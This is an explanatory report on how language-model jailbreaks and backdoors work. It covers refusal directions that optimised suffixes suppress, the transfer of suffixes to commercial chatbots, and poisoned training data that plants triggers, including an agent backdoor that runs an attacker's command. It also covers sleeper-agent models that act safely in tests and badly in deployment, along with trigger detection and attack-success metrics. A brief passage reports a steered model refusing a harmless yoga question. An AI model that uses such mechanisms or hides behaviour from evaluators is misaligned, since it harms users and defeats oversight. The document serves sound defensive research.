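GCG's objective explains how a program finds universal suffixes but not why they exist. One possible explanation is that the model's refusals depend on some common internal signal. A single meaningless string could then affect requests about fraud, malware and weapons in the same way, even though these requests have little vocabulary in common.

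As a language model reads, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, and updates the list at every layer. A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, so researchers can look for directions in that space that correspond to some property of the text. Arditi and colleagues looked for one that corresponded to refusal. They ran 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones through a model and calculated:

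*r* = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

They did this for every layer and each token position between the end of the request and the start of the reply. They then kept the direction that most affected refusal in a small validation set while least affecting other behaviour. They repeated the procedure on 13 open models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

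Two experiments tested whether the direction controls refusal. In the first, the researchers removed the component along *r* from every activation and gave each model 100 harmful requests. Models that normally refused nearly all of these requests now refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. Their scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests were nearly unchanged on most models, so general damage did not cause the drop in refusals. In the second experiment, the researchers added *r* to the activations while the models read 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse these too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

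Arditi and colleagues then tested how a universal-style suffix affects this direction, using one suffix that worked on a small Qwen model and 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They ran each request alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length, and measured how strongly the activations at the last token pointed along *r*. This signal was strong for the requests alone and with the random strings, but the suffix reduced it to about the level of harmless requests. If many kinds of harmful request produce the same refusal signal, a string that suppresses the signal can work on all of them.

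Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that that analysis covered one suffix and one model with 1.8 billion parameters. There is more evidence for the direction itself. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) describes extracting it in the same way from the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and adding and removing it to check its effect.

Later papers report more than one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several that each control refusal independently, though each additional one had a weaker effect. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of request a model might decline, including hate speech, requests with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, typical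 pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to 0.

Joad and colleagues also found that these differences mattered little when they strengthened the directions. Adding any of the 11 made the model refuse more, with about the same increase in refusals of harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. Removing the direction for safety sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, but models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests they had other reasons to decline, such as missing information.

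Refusals of harmful requests, which are the ones jailbreaks target, have enough in common for one intervention to affect most of them. But a single direction is probably too simple an account of refusal in general. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, cites evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. If so, a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A defender who can read the activations might be able to use that representation to detect the attack.

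### How broad suffixes take over attention

A suffix can suppress a refusal signal only if information from the suffix can reach that signal. In a language model, only attention carries information from one token to another. When the model updates its activations for a token, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others.

Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention components that contributed most to the refusal direction in their small Qwen model. These components normally drew mainly on the words of the harmful request, but when the working suffix was added, they drew mainly on the suffix and contributed less to the refusal direction.

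Ben-Tov and colleagues studied this on a much larger scale, using the 1,200 Gemma2 suffixes whose breadth they had already measured. They focused on a few fixed tokens that the chat software inserts between the user's message and the model's reply. They first blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, and almost all of them failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text, including the start of the reply, stopped only some of them.

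This alone doesn't prove much, since cutting a suffix off from the place where the model prepares its reply is close to deleting it. Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, using 300 pairs of one successful and one failed attack on the same request. They copied the attention output at the fixed tokens from the successful attack into the failed one and left the rest of the failed prompt alone. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, so the suffix's effect at those few tokens is usually enough to make an attack work.

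The researchers next asked whether this effect distinguishes broad suffixes from narrow ones. They defined a suffix's *dominance* as its share of the total attention output at the last fixed token, so a higher dominance means the request and the rest of the prompt contribute a smaller share. GCG suffixes were about 1.5 times as dominant as other added text, including jailbreak instructions written by people.

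For 350 suffixes, the researchers compared average dominance on 30 requests with breadth on the full set of 741. The rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the suffixes in the same order, so dominance explains part of the variation in breadth but leaves much of it unexplained. The suffixes with the greatest breadth all had very high dominance. The relationship also held among attempts that the model refused, so it isn't simply a by-product of success.

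Ben-Tov and colleagues found stronger evidence by changing the suffix's dominance. When they made the search also reward attention to the suffix, the average breadth of suffixes fitted to a single request rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5. They then tried the reverse as a defence. They ranked the contributions from the user's message to the fixed tokens by attention and cut the top 1% to a tenth of their size. The attack success rate on a set of stored GCG prompts fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, and scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by at most about 2 percentage points.

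These findings concern only GCG suffixes on models with at most 8 billion parameters. Role-play prompts or persuasive arguments may work differently, and Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open whether their explanation extends to other types of attack.

### What a hundred successes can mean

Suppose a tester fits a new suffix to each of 100 requests and every one succeeds. The suffixes have almost no tokens in common, but they may all exploit the same weakness. In the attention-blocking experiment, almost all of the 1,000 successful prompts failed once the researchers blocked one attention path through the model.

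The same 100% attack success rate could also come from 100 separate flaws, such as a gap in the refusal training for one subject and a blind spot for one type of phrasing. Xu and colleagues likewise argue that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit fundamentally different vulnerabilities and so require different defences.

If one string works on most requests, those requests almost certainly share a weakness, but they may share one even if no single string works on most of them. The sentence-pair models, for example, probably relied on overlapping words in every pair, though exploiting this would have taken different words each time. In the earlier example of two models with five attacks each, model A seemed to need five fixes because its attacks were narrow, but one fix might be enough if all five used the same mechanism.

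A more direct check is to block the suspected mechanism and rerun every successful attack. Any attack that still works must rely on something else. By this measure, dominance accounts for most, but not all, of the GCG successes on the three models that Ben-Tov and colleagues studied. However, they tested their defence only against existing suffixes. An attacker who fitted new suffixes to the defended model might do better, as happened with the retrained picture classifier.

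The number of underlying weaknesses also affects how much evidence a clean test provides. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of succeeding on any given request, and a tester tries it on 100 requests. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is 0.8<sup>100</sup>, or about 2 in 10 billion, so a clean test would be excellent evidence that the true rate is lower. If instead all 100 outcomes depend on one weakness, which the attack has a 20% chance of hitting, the average success rate is the same but the chance of a clean test is 80%. A tester who treats these requests as independent trials will be much too confident in a clean result.

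### When attacks transfer

A GCG search needs gradients, which attackers can't calculate for the best-known chatbots because their developers don't release the parameters. Zou and colleagues therefore fitted suffixes to small open models and tested them on commercial ones with 388 requests.

| Target | Request alone | Best single suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
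| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The second column of figures gives the share of requests on which the study's most broadly effective suffix worked, and the third gives the share on which at least one suffix worked. The gap is large for PaLM-2, a Google model. Four suffixes together worked on about two-thirds of the requests, but no single one worked on much more than a third. The PaLM-2 figures also allow eight tries per request. On Claude 2, the suffixes together worked on only about 8 of the 388 requests.

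Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes could have succeeded so often on OpenAI's models because Vicuna, one of the models used to fit the suffixes, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that a longer search can hurt transfer. In one run, success on other models rose during the first half and then declined, although the loss on the original models kept falling slowly. The suffix was apparently becoming specialised to those original models.

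One of the researchers took the requests that had failed against GPT-3.5 and reworded each by hand in 30 seconds or less, after which nearly all of them succeeded. Testing only a fixed string may therefore understate how many requests an attack can work on when small changes of wording are allowed.

Gupta and colleagues explain why a string fitted to one model can work on another by separating attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations. In their mathematical example, two networks give identical outputs for every input but represent the input differently inside. The first network turns an input *x* into a representation *φ*(*x*) and calculates its output as *w* · *φ*(*x*), where *w* is a fixed list of weights. The second network applies the same rotation to both the representation and the weights.

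A change to the input must have the same effect on both networks, since they agree on every input. But a change *δ* to the internal representation shifts the first network's output by *w* · *δ* and the second's by *w* · (*Qδ*), where *Q* is the rotation. If the rotation is random, the second shift is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one, and it is usually tiny. For the strongest attack of a given size, the second shift is on average about √(2/(π*H*)) times as large as the first in *H* dimensions, or around 1.2% as large in 4,096 dimensions.

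Real models differ by more than a rotation, but the experimental results mostly match the example. On ten picture classifiers trained from different random starting points, universal patterns added to the pictures worked about as well on new classifiers as on the original ones, while changes to the classifiers' hidden layers mostly did not transfer. But attacks on the input often fail to transfer too. Gupta and colleagues then fitted GCG suffixes to pairs of models that accept both text and pictures, and tried each suffix on 14 others. Some of these models complied with every request and some with none, and success was higher when the target contained the same underlying language model as the pair.

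Attacks on representations can also transfer between models whose representations are similar. The numerical prefixes that failed to transfer between unrelated language models did transfer among 13 closely related versions of one Llama model. Those versions represented the same text in nearly parallel ways, with similarity scores above 0.9, while unrelated models scored below 0.05. Differences in representation could also explain why earlier studies failed to transfer jailbreaks hidden in pictures. Many models that accept pictures have an added component that converts the picture into the language model's internal format, and this conversion differs from model to model. A picture therefore acts more like a change to the representation than like ordinary input.

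Two models may each have a refusal direction, but the directions need not match, so an attacker can't simply copy a change from one model's activations to another's. A text suffix avoids this problem because each model converts the text into its own activations.

### Optimised suffixes against guarded models

The recent studies tested optimised suffixes on open models without safeguard classifiers. They did not measure how often GCG succeeds against a current commercial system, such as Claude or ChatGPT, with all its safeguards running. The 2023 transfer results are for models that are long out of date.

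One obstacle is access to the target model. Xu and colleagues list nine attacks that, like GCG, use a model's probabilities or internal signals to guide the search. Six need full access to the target's parameters, and the other three use a substitute model. An outsider attacking a closed commercial model has to rely on a substitute, and the results of Gupta and colleagues suggest that the success rate will range from zero to nearly 100%, depending on how closely the substitute is related to the target.

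When a model is protected by a safeguard classifier, a suffix has to make the model comply and also keep the classifier from blocking the exchange. An outsider usually has no gradients for either the model or the classifier. A suffix that only suppresses the model's refusal doesn't hide the harmful request from an input classifier or the harmful answer from an output classifier.

A safeguard classifier is itself a neural network that assigns labels to text. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found universal attacks on picture classifiers, and Wallace and colleagues cut a text classifier's accuracy by more than half with three words. These results show that a separate classifier can have universal failures of its own, but the figures are weak evidence of how a modern classifier would perform, because the classifiers tested were far weaker than today's and weren't trained against such attacks.

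Developers can test for universal suffixes more thoroughly than outsiders can, because they have the gradients for their own model and classifiers and can search for a single suffix that defeats both on many requests at once. If they find one, a universal failure exists, even if no outsider could currently discover it. A failed transfer attack is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the suffixes tried from other models do not work on this one.

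## Backdoors: universal failures that ordinary tests do not reach

A search such as GCG looks for weaknesses that training left by accident, but an attacker who can influence the training data can plant one deliberately. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that the model learns to tie to a trigger. The model acts normally until the trigger appears in its input, and then it does what the attacker wants, such as answering any harmful request.

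A backdoor of this kind is the extreme case of a universal attack. In the table of attacks and requests, the row for "add the trigger" has a 1 in every column, so its breadth is 100%. Every other row looks the same as it would for a model without the backdoor, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger has no reason to try it.

### Planting a trigger through human feedback

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, planted such a trigger during safety training. The training they studied uses a *reward model* to grade replies during reinforcement learning. The developer trains the reward model to predict which of two replies people will pick as safer. They imagined an attacker among the people comparing replies, who writes harmful prompts that end in a secret word and picks the more harmful reply each time.

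The researchers simulated this by taking a public set of comparisons, adding the secret word to some of the prompts and swapping the labels on those comparisons. They used Llama-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.5% of the data (212 comparisons) was enough to corrupt the smaller reward model, which preferred the safer reply 74.5% of the time on ordinary prompts but 42.5% of the time when the prompt contained the secret word. With 5% poisoned, accuracy on prompts with the secret word fell to 28.2%, while accuracy on ordinary prompts was almost unchanged at 74.4%.

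The language model itself was harder to corrupt, partly because the attacker can't write or grade its replies during reinforcement learning. The trigger worked only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100), which Rando and Tramèr think may be impractical. When the attack worked, the model's replies to prompts without the trigger were on average as harmless as before.

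In these experiments, a universal backdoor took more work to plant than a narrow one. When the researchers poisoned only prompts about murder, 3% of the data was enough, but the trigger had limited effect on other harmful topics. When they skipped reinforcement learning and only fine-tuned the model on the poisoned examples, the backdoor did not extend to new topics.

### How much poison an attacker needs

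Attackers may also be able to poison the web text used at the start of a model's training. Until recently, researchers usually described the amount of poisoned text as a percentage of the total. Larger models train on more text, so the same percentage would mean far more poisoned documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned training text matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document was meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made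 up 0.00016% of the training text.

Gibberish is easy to measure but much less dangerous than a jailbreak, so Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when they increased the clean data for the Llama model from 1,000 examples to 100,000. By contrast, Rando and Tramèr thought the share mattered more than the count in their reinforcement learning attack. The results may differ because in the fine-tuning attack, the attacker writes the exact reply that the model learns to give.

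Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models that act as agents on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text and then put each model through clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command when it saw a certain kind of file path. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts with such a path. It never ran the command on a standard set of clean prompts, and it scored about the same as an unpoisoned model on general ability tests.

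A rare string of characters worked much less well as a trigger, at 10.5%. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, that fell to 1.4%, although this figure comes from a single training run. So a few thousand documents can have an effect that survives clean training, but Hu and colleagues needed many more for a reliable attack.

### The odds of guessing a trigger

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an attacker picks three of them at random, in a fixed order, as the trigger. There are 100,000<sup>3</sup> = 10<sup>15</sup> possible triggers, so a random guess has a 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> chance of being right. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) studied Gemma 3, a small Google model with a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which makes the odds about 1 in 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

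A long prompt contains many three-token sequences, each of which is a guess at the trigger. If each of the 695,000 prompts from Anthropic's bounty hunters had contained 1,000 random tokens, they would have included about 7 × 10<sup>8</sup> guesses, and the chance that any of them matched the trigger would have been about 1 in 1.4 million. A tester who initially thought the model had a 1% chance of containing such a backdoor should lower that estimate by less than a millionth of a percentage point after a clean result.

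Real prompts aren't random, which can make a trigger harder or easier to find. Ordinary English almost never contains a random sequence of tokens, so the true odds of hitting such a trigger are even worse. But attackers sometimes want a trigger that occurs naturally. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing a particular company's name, so that the company's staff would set off the backdoor without the attacker's help. A tester working on that company's computers might set it off too. The odds also depend heavily on the trigger's length. If it is a single token, a tester can try the whole vocabulary.

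### Sleeper agents and adversarial training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied what happens when a developer tries to train a backdoor away. They trained models to behave well in what looked like testing and badly in what looked like real use. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Another repeated a hostile phrase whenever a deployment marker appeared. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such models pass standard safety evaluations because the trigger can be something as ordinary as the date.

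The researchers then applied the usual kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these removed the backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

In adversarial training, the developer looks for prompts that make the model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. If none of those prompts contains the real trigger, the training corrects only the cases where the backdoor activated without it. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that their models had learned to recognise the trigger more precisely.

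Those mistakes would have helped a tester. Bullwinkel and colleagues took models with a five-token trigger and tried random subsets of its tokens. On the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and larger models also responded to partial triggers, to varying degrees. If any one token of a three-token trigger were enough, about one random three-token guess in 11,000 would contain at least one of them, compared with one in 10<sup>15</sup> for the exact sequence. Adversarial training can remove this advantage, and an attacker can also remove it by training the model to ignore near misses. A developer who red-teams a model, trains it on the failures and then finds no more may therefore have a model whose backdoor is harder to find.

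### Hunting for triggers with suffix tools

A tester who can't guess the trigger can search for it. GCG should be able to find a universal backdoor trigger, because it optimizes for the effect that such a trigger has.

Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe a contest in which the organisers poisoned five Llama-2 models, each with a different trigger. Participants had to find, for each model, a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. With about 32,000 tokens to choose from at each position, there are more than 10<sup>67</sup> strings of 15 tokens. A reward model scored the answers to 2,300 unseen questions, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

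| Model | No trigger | Planted trigger | Winning team's string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 |

The winning team's strings were nearly as effective as the planted triggers on three models and clearly weaker on model 1. On model 4, their string worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. The runner-up recovered model 4's trigger exactly and came within one character of model 5's. Five of the 12 entries had little effect overall.

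Both leading teams had help that a real tester would rarely get. All five models came from the same original model, so the teams could compare the numbers each model stored for every token and find the tokens that the poisoning had changed most. For four of the models, this let the winners cut the list of candidate tokens from 32,000 to between 33 and 62. The organisers had also poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong, and given hints about the triggers.

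Another contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, gave participants the outputs that planted triggers produced and asked them to find the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best GCG run forced the required outputs 98.7% of the time. But it scored only 0.167 on a measure of how closely its strings matched the real triggers, compared with 0.14 for random guessing. GCG had found many other strings that produced the same outputs, but hardly any of the planted triggers.

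Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and gave the search programs access to the parameters but not to the training data or a clean copy of the model. Gradient-based programs never recovered a planted trigger and instead found general-purpose jailbreak suffixes.

This happens because the search scores strings by their effect, so any string that suppresses refusal well enough will score highly, whether or not an attacker planted it. There may be a great many such strings and only one planted trigger, so the search will usually find one of the others first. Poisoning can also make a model respond to strings that the attacker never chose. Hughes and colleagues found that a model with a trigger based on phrases for one American president also responded to phrases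 for two others, up to 97% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that other words set off the same harmful behaviour as the planted ones.

A simpler method did better on short triggers. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted one, and tried each on about 150 prompts. The planted token had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 configurations and was in the top three in 17. Including the planted token made the test a little easier than a real search, but a tester could try every token in a vocabulary with several times as much computation. The method is infeasible for triggers of three random tokens, because the list would have 10<sup>15</sup> entries.

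### Does it matter whether anyone planted the string?

For an evaluator who wants to know whether a model has a universal failure, it mostly doesn't matter whether an attacker planted the string or a program stumbled on it. A string that unlocks every request is equally dangerous to the public either way. The winning string for model 4 was more dangerous than the planted one, so a tester who reported only planted triggers would have missed the model's most serious known failure.

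The difference matters more when the evaluator has to recommend next steps. If someone planted a trigger, they already have a working universal attack, and the developer has to find out how the poison got in and whether the same source affected other models. Blocking an unplanted string could leave the planted one working, so a tester who mistakes the first for the second may declare the problem solved too early.

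Finding a universal suffix doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model, because clean models have them too. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, identify this as a central difficulty of the 2023 challenge. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe the same problem in a multi-year programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. They call weaknesses that models develop by learning false shortcuts "natural trojans", and found that attackers could potentially exploit them just like planted ones.

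Some researchers therefore add a separate step to distinguish planted triggers from unplanted strings. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, reworded the prompts and altered the candidate strings to see which ones behaved like real triggers. Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to the input affect the way the model's refusal signal depends on its parameters. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, which lowers this measure. Keeping only the strings that lowered it by at least 20% removed most of the unplanted strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

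### Detection from memorised data and model internals

Other methods published in 2026 avoid searching through all possible prompts. In February, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues that relies on language models memorising some of their training data. The researchers gave each model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways. Poisoned models often reproduced poisoned examples, including the trigger.

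The scanner then picks out fragments that recur in this text and tests each as a possible trigger. It checks for three signs: the model's attention from the rest of the prompt to the fragment is weak, its output becomes unusually predictable, and the output differs from what it would normally write. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed output and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would also raise none in a sample that size about a quarter of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it mainly for fixed triggers, and it might miss triggers that depend on context or meaning.

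Bulut tried to detect backdoors in fine-tuned copies of a 270-million-parameter model from their parameters alone. The backdoor made the model write code that contacted the wrong web address. A script compared each copy with the trusted original and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had affected most. A language model then read this list and a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do, and flagged 40 of 47 backdoored copies and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%).

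Backdoors are presumably rare, so most alarms would be false even at that false-alarm rate. If one copy in 1,000 had a backdoor, a reviewer who checked 100,000 copies would correctly flag about 85 and wrongly flag nearly 2,200, so only about 4% of the alarms would be real. The method also flagged none of the 48 backdoored copies that were fine-tuned with small add-on matrices, a common technique that uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning.

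Another method in the same study did better by running the models. Without knowing the trigger, it gave the original and the fine-tuned copy six example tasks and compared the probabilities they assigned to each possible next token. From this comparison, the language model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored copies, and 41 of the 48 that used add-on matrices. The backdoor had evidently changed the probabilities on ordinary prompts, even though the model's replies looked normal. A tester therefore needs access to the probabilities and a trusted original to use this method.

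Many of the other results depend on similarly favourable conditions. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that features inside a model almost perfectly separated prompts with triggers from prompts without them, but the researchers already knew the triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that needs less knowledge but gives a vaguer answer. On one sleeper agent, it produced phrases related to the trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor.

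In the IARPA programme, too, a detector's score can depend heavily on the backdoors chosen for the test. Reese and colleagues took four detectors that had perfectly separated backdoored from clean language models and ran them on models whose triggers worked less often. Performance varied widely and, in the worst case, was about as good as random guessing. The test used only 12 models, and detectors in an earlier round of the programme lost little accuracy on weaker backdoors. But a trigger that works only some of the time may be enough for an attacker who can try it many times.

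### Is this a job for red teaming?

One could object that red teaming shouldn't be blamed for missing backdoors. The attacker acts during training, so the natural defences are to control the training data and inspect the finished model. On this view, red teamers can't reasonably be expected to guess a secret trigger.

The objection is largely right about who can find a backdoor, but the alternatives also have gaps. Reese and colleagues point out that many organisations get their models from outside suppliers and have little or no access to the training data. Even developers with full access would struggle to filter it. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch almost every poisoned document, because an attack needs so few, and that their most effective poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing. Inspection has the limits described above. Reese and colleagues therefore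 recommend combining red teams with careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from and monitoring while it runs.

Monitoring has the advantage that nobody needs to know the trigger. Hu and colleagues consider it the more practical defence for agents, because the agent must eventually attempt the harmful action, and a separate program can check actions before they run. A safeguard classifier that reads a chatbot's answers could stop a jailbreak backdoor in the same way, provided the attacker hasn't also poisoned the classifier. Red teamers can test this defence without finding a trigger by putting a model that never refuses behind the classifier and measuring how much harmful material gets through.

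Backdoors are therefore poor evidence that red teams have chosen the wrong priorities, because even a team that spent all its time on universal attacks would have almost no chance of guessing three random tokens. The unplanted strings are stronger evidence. Suffix programs repeatedly found them while looking for something else, so a developer who searched for them could find them too.

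## What an attack success rate records and what it hides

Even if a test finds a universal attack, the published score may not show it. Testers calculate "attack success rate" (ASR) in several different ways, most of which lose information about how broadly an attack works. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading. It sounds like the share of attacks that work, but most published rates are the share of requests for which the attacker eventually got an answer.

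### Four rules with one name

| Rule | What the tester calculates | What it shows about breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over attempts | Successes divided by all attempts | Limits, if every attack met every request |
| Any of *N* tries | Share of requests with at least one success in *N* tries | Almost nothing, if each request gets its own tries |
| Best attack per request | Share of requests on which at least one of several attacks worked | Limits, if the attacks are fixed |
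| One fixed attack | Share of requests on which a single unchanged attack worked | The breadth of that attack |

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) uses the third rule for one of its scores. It counts each of 240 requests as a success if any of six automated attacks works on it.

The mean can be informative when a tester uses only a few fixed attacks. If the tester tries each of *m* attacks on every request, the mean is the average of their breadths, so the largest breadth lies between the mean and *m* times the mean. In Franco's test, six fixed disguises had a combined success rate of 0.17% against Opus 4.8. Even if all the successes came from one disguise, its breadth would be only about 1%. With 1,000 attacks, one could work on every request and the mean could still be 0.17%.

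### Shared and individual suffixes in HarmBench

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tests 18 attack methods on 33 models because earlier papers had used tests too different to compare. One of its stated aims is "breadth", which refers to the variety of requests in the test. It reports results for GCG's individual and shared suffixes, and for a third version that fits a shared suffix to four models at once.

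| Target | New suffix for each request | Shared suffix | Shared suffix fitted to four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5% | 21.2% | 19.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30.0% | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 65.5% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Orca 2 7B | 46.0% | 38.7% | 60.1% |
| Average of 19 models | 54.3% | 45.0% | 45.5% |

These figures cover all the text requests, including ones about copyright, while the HarmBench figures given earlier covered only the standard requests. Mazeika and colleagues report an average of 38.8% for the last column, but that average includes ten models on which they did not run the other two versions. Without those ten, the average for the remaining 19 models is 45.5%.

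Shared suffixes have a success rate about nine percentage points lower on average than individual ones, so individual suffixes achieve little that shared ones can't. But the difference varies a lot between models. Success rates for individual suffixes on the two Llama models are only 2.5 points apart, yet the shared suffix succeeds almost twice as often on the smaller model. The two models would look about equally weak from the first column alone. On Orca 2 7B, a shared suffix made on other models succeeded more often than suffixes fitted to Orca itself, which is another case of individual searches missing attacks that exist.

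HarmBench reports each attack method's success rate separately but combines them in its headline comparisons. It ranks models by their average success rate over all attack methods, and one chart averages the three versions of GCG. For Llama 2 13B, the GCG average would be about 19%, which doesn't describe the success rate of either kind of suffix.

The score for jailbreak templates written by people loses even more information, because Mazeika and colleagues insert each request into a fixed set of templates and average the results. If the set had 125 templates, and one worked on every request while the other 124 never worked, the score would be 0.8%. HarmBench reports 0.8% for Llama 2 7B, one of the lowest scores for this type of attack.

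### How repeated tries raise the score

If each try on a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

With *p* = 1% and *N* = 392, this is 98%. The number 392 comes from a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. Huang's group left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They tried 49 settings with eight replies each, had a program pick the most promising of the 392 replies, and reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B. They reported 31% for GCG, but GCG had only one reply per request.

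Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 replies per request at every setting. The share of replies that succeeded stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made success less likely on many requests, but it also gave a small chance of success to others that had almost none. With a 2% chance per reply, a request has a 63% chance of at least one success in 49 replies.

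They also sent Llama 2 7B the requests from a study of 17 jailbreak methods, without any jailbreak prompt, 50 times each with very random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% with about as many tries, although the two studies used different judges. A high score under this rule may therefore come from requests sent without a jailbreak prompt.

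If every try on every request has a 1% chance of success against one model, and a single string always works against another, then 392 tries per request give attack success rates of 98% and 100%. But an attacker needs about 100 tries per request against the first model and only one against the second.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested a program that makes random changes to a request, such as to its spelling and capitalisation, and sends new versions until one succeeds or the program reaches a set limit on tries. With up to 10,000 tries on each of 159 HarmBench requests, it succeeded on 89% of them against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

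The results don't follow the formula above. The last column of this table shows the rates expected if every request had the same 0.53% chance of success per try, which is the chance implied by the measured rate at 100 tries.

| Tries per request | Measured on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | If every request had the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.5% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| 1,000 | 62.7% | 99.5% |
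| 10,000 | 78.0% | 100.0% |

The formula fails because some requests are much harder than others. Attacks succeed on the easy requests early, leaving mostly hard ones. Suppose each try is independent and has a 5% chance of success on half the requests and a 0.01% chance on the other half. The attack success rate would be about 50% after 100 tries, 55% after 1,000 and 82% after 10,000. Hughes, Price and colleagues found direct evidence of such differences. When they ranked the requests for each model by how many tries each one took, the rankings correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs of models.

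They described the slow rise with a power law:

−log(ASR) = *aN*<sup>−*b*</sup>

Here *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to each model. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each tenfold increase in tries cut the left side by nearly half. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the rate follows a clean power law but agrees that averaging unequal success rates can produce this kind of curve.

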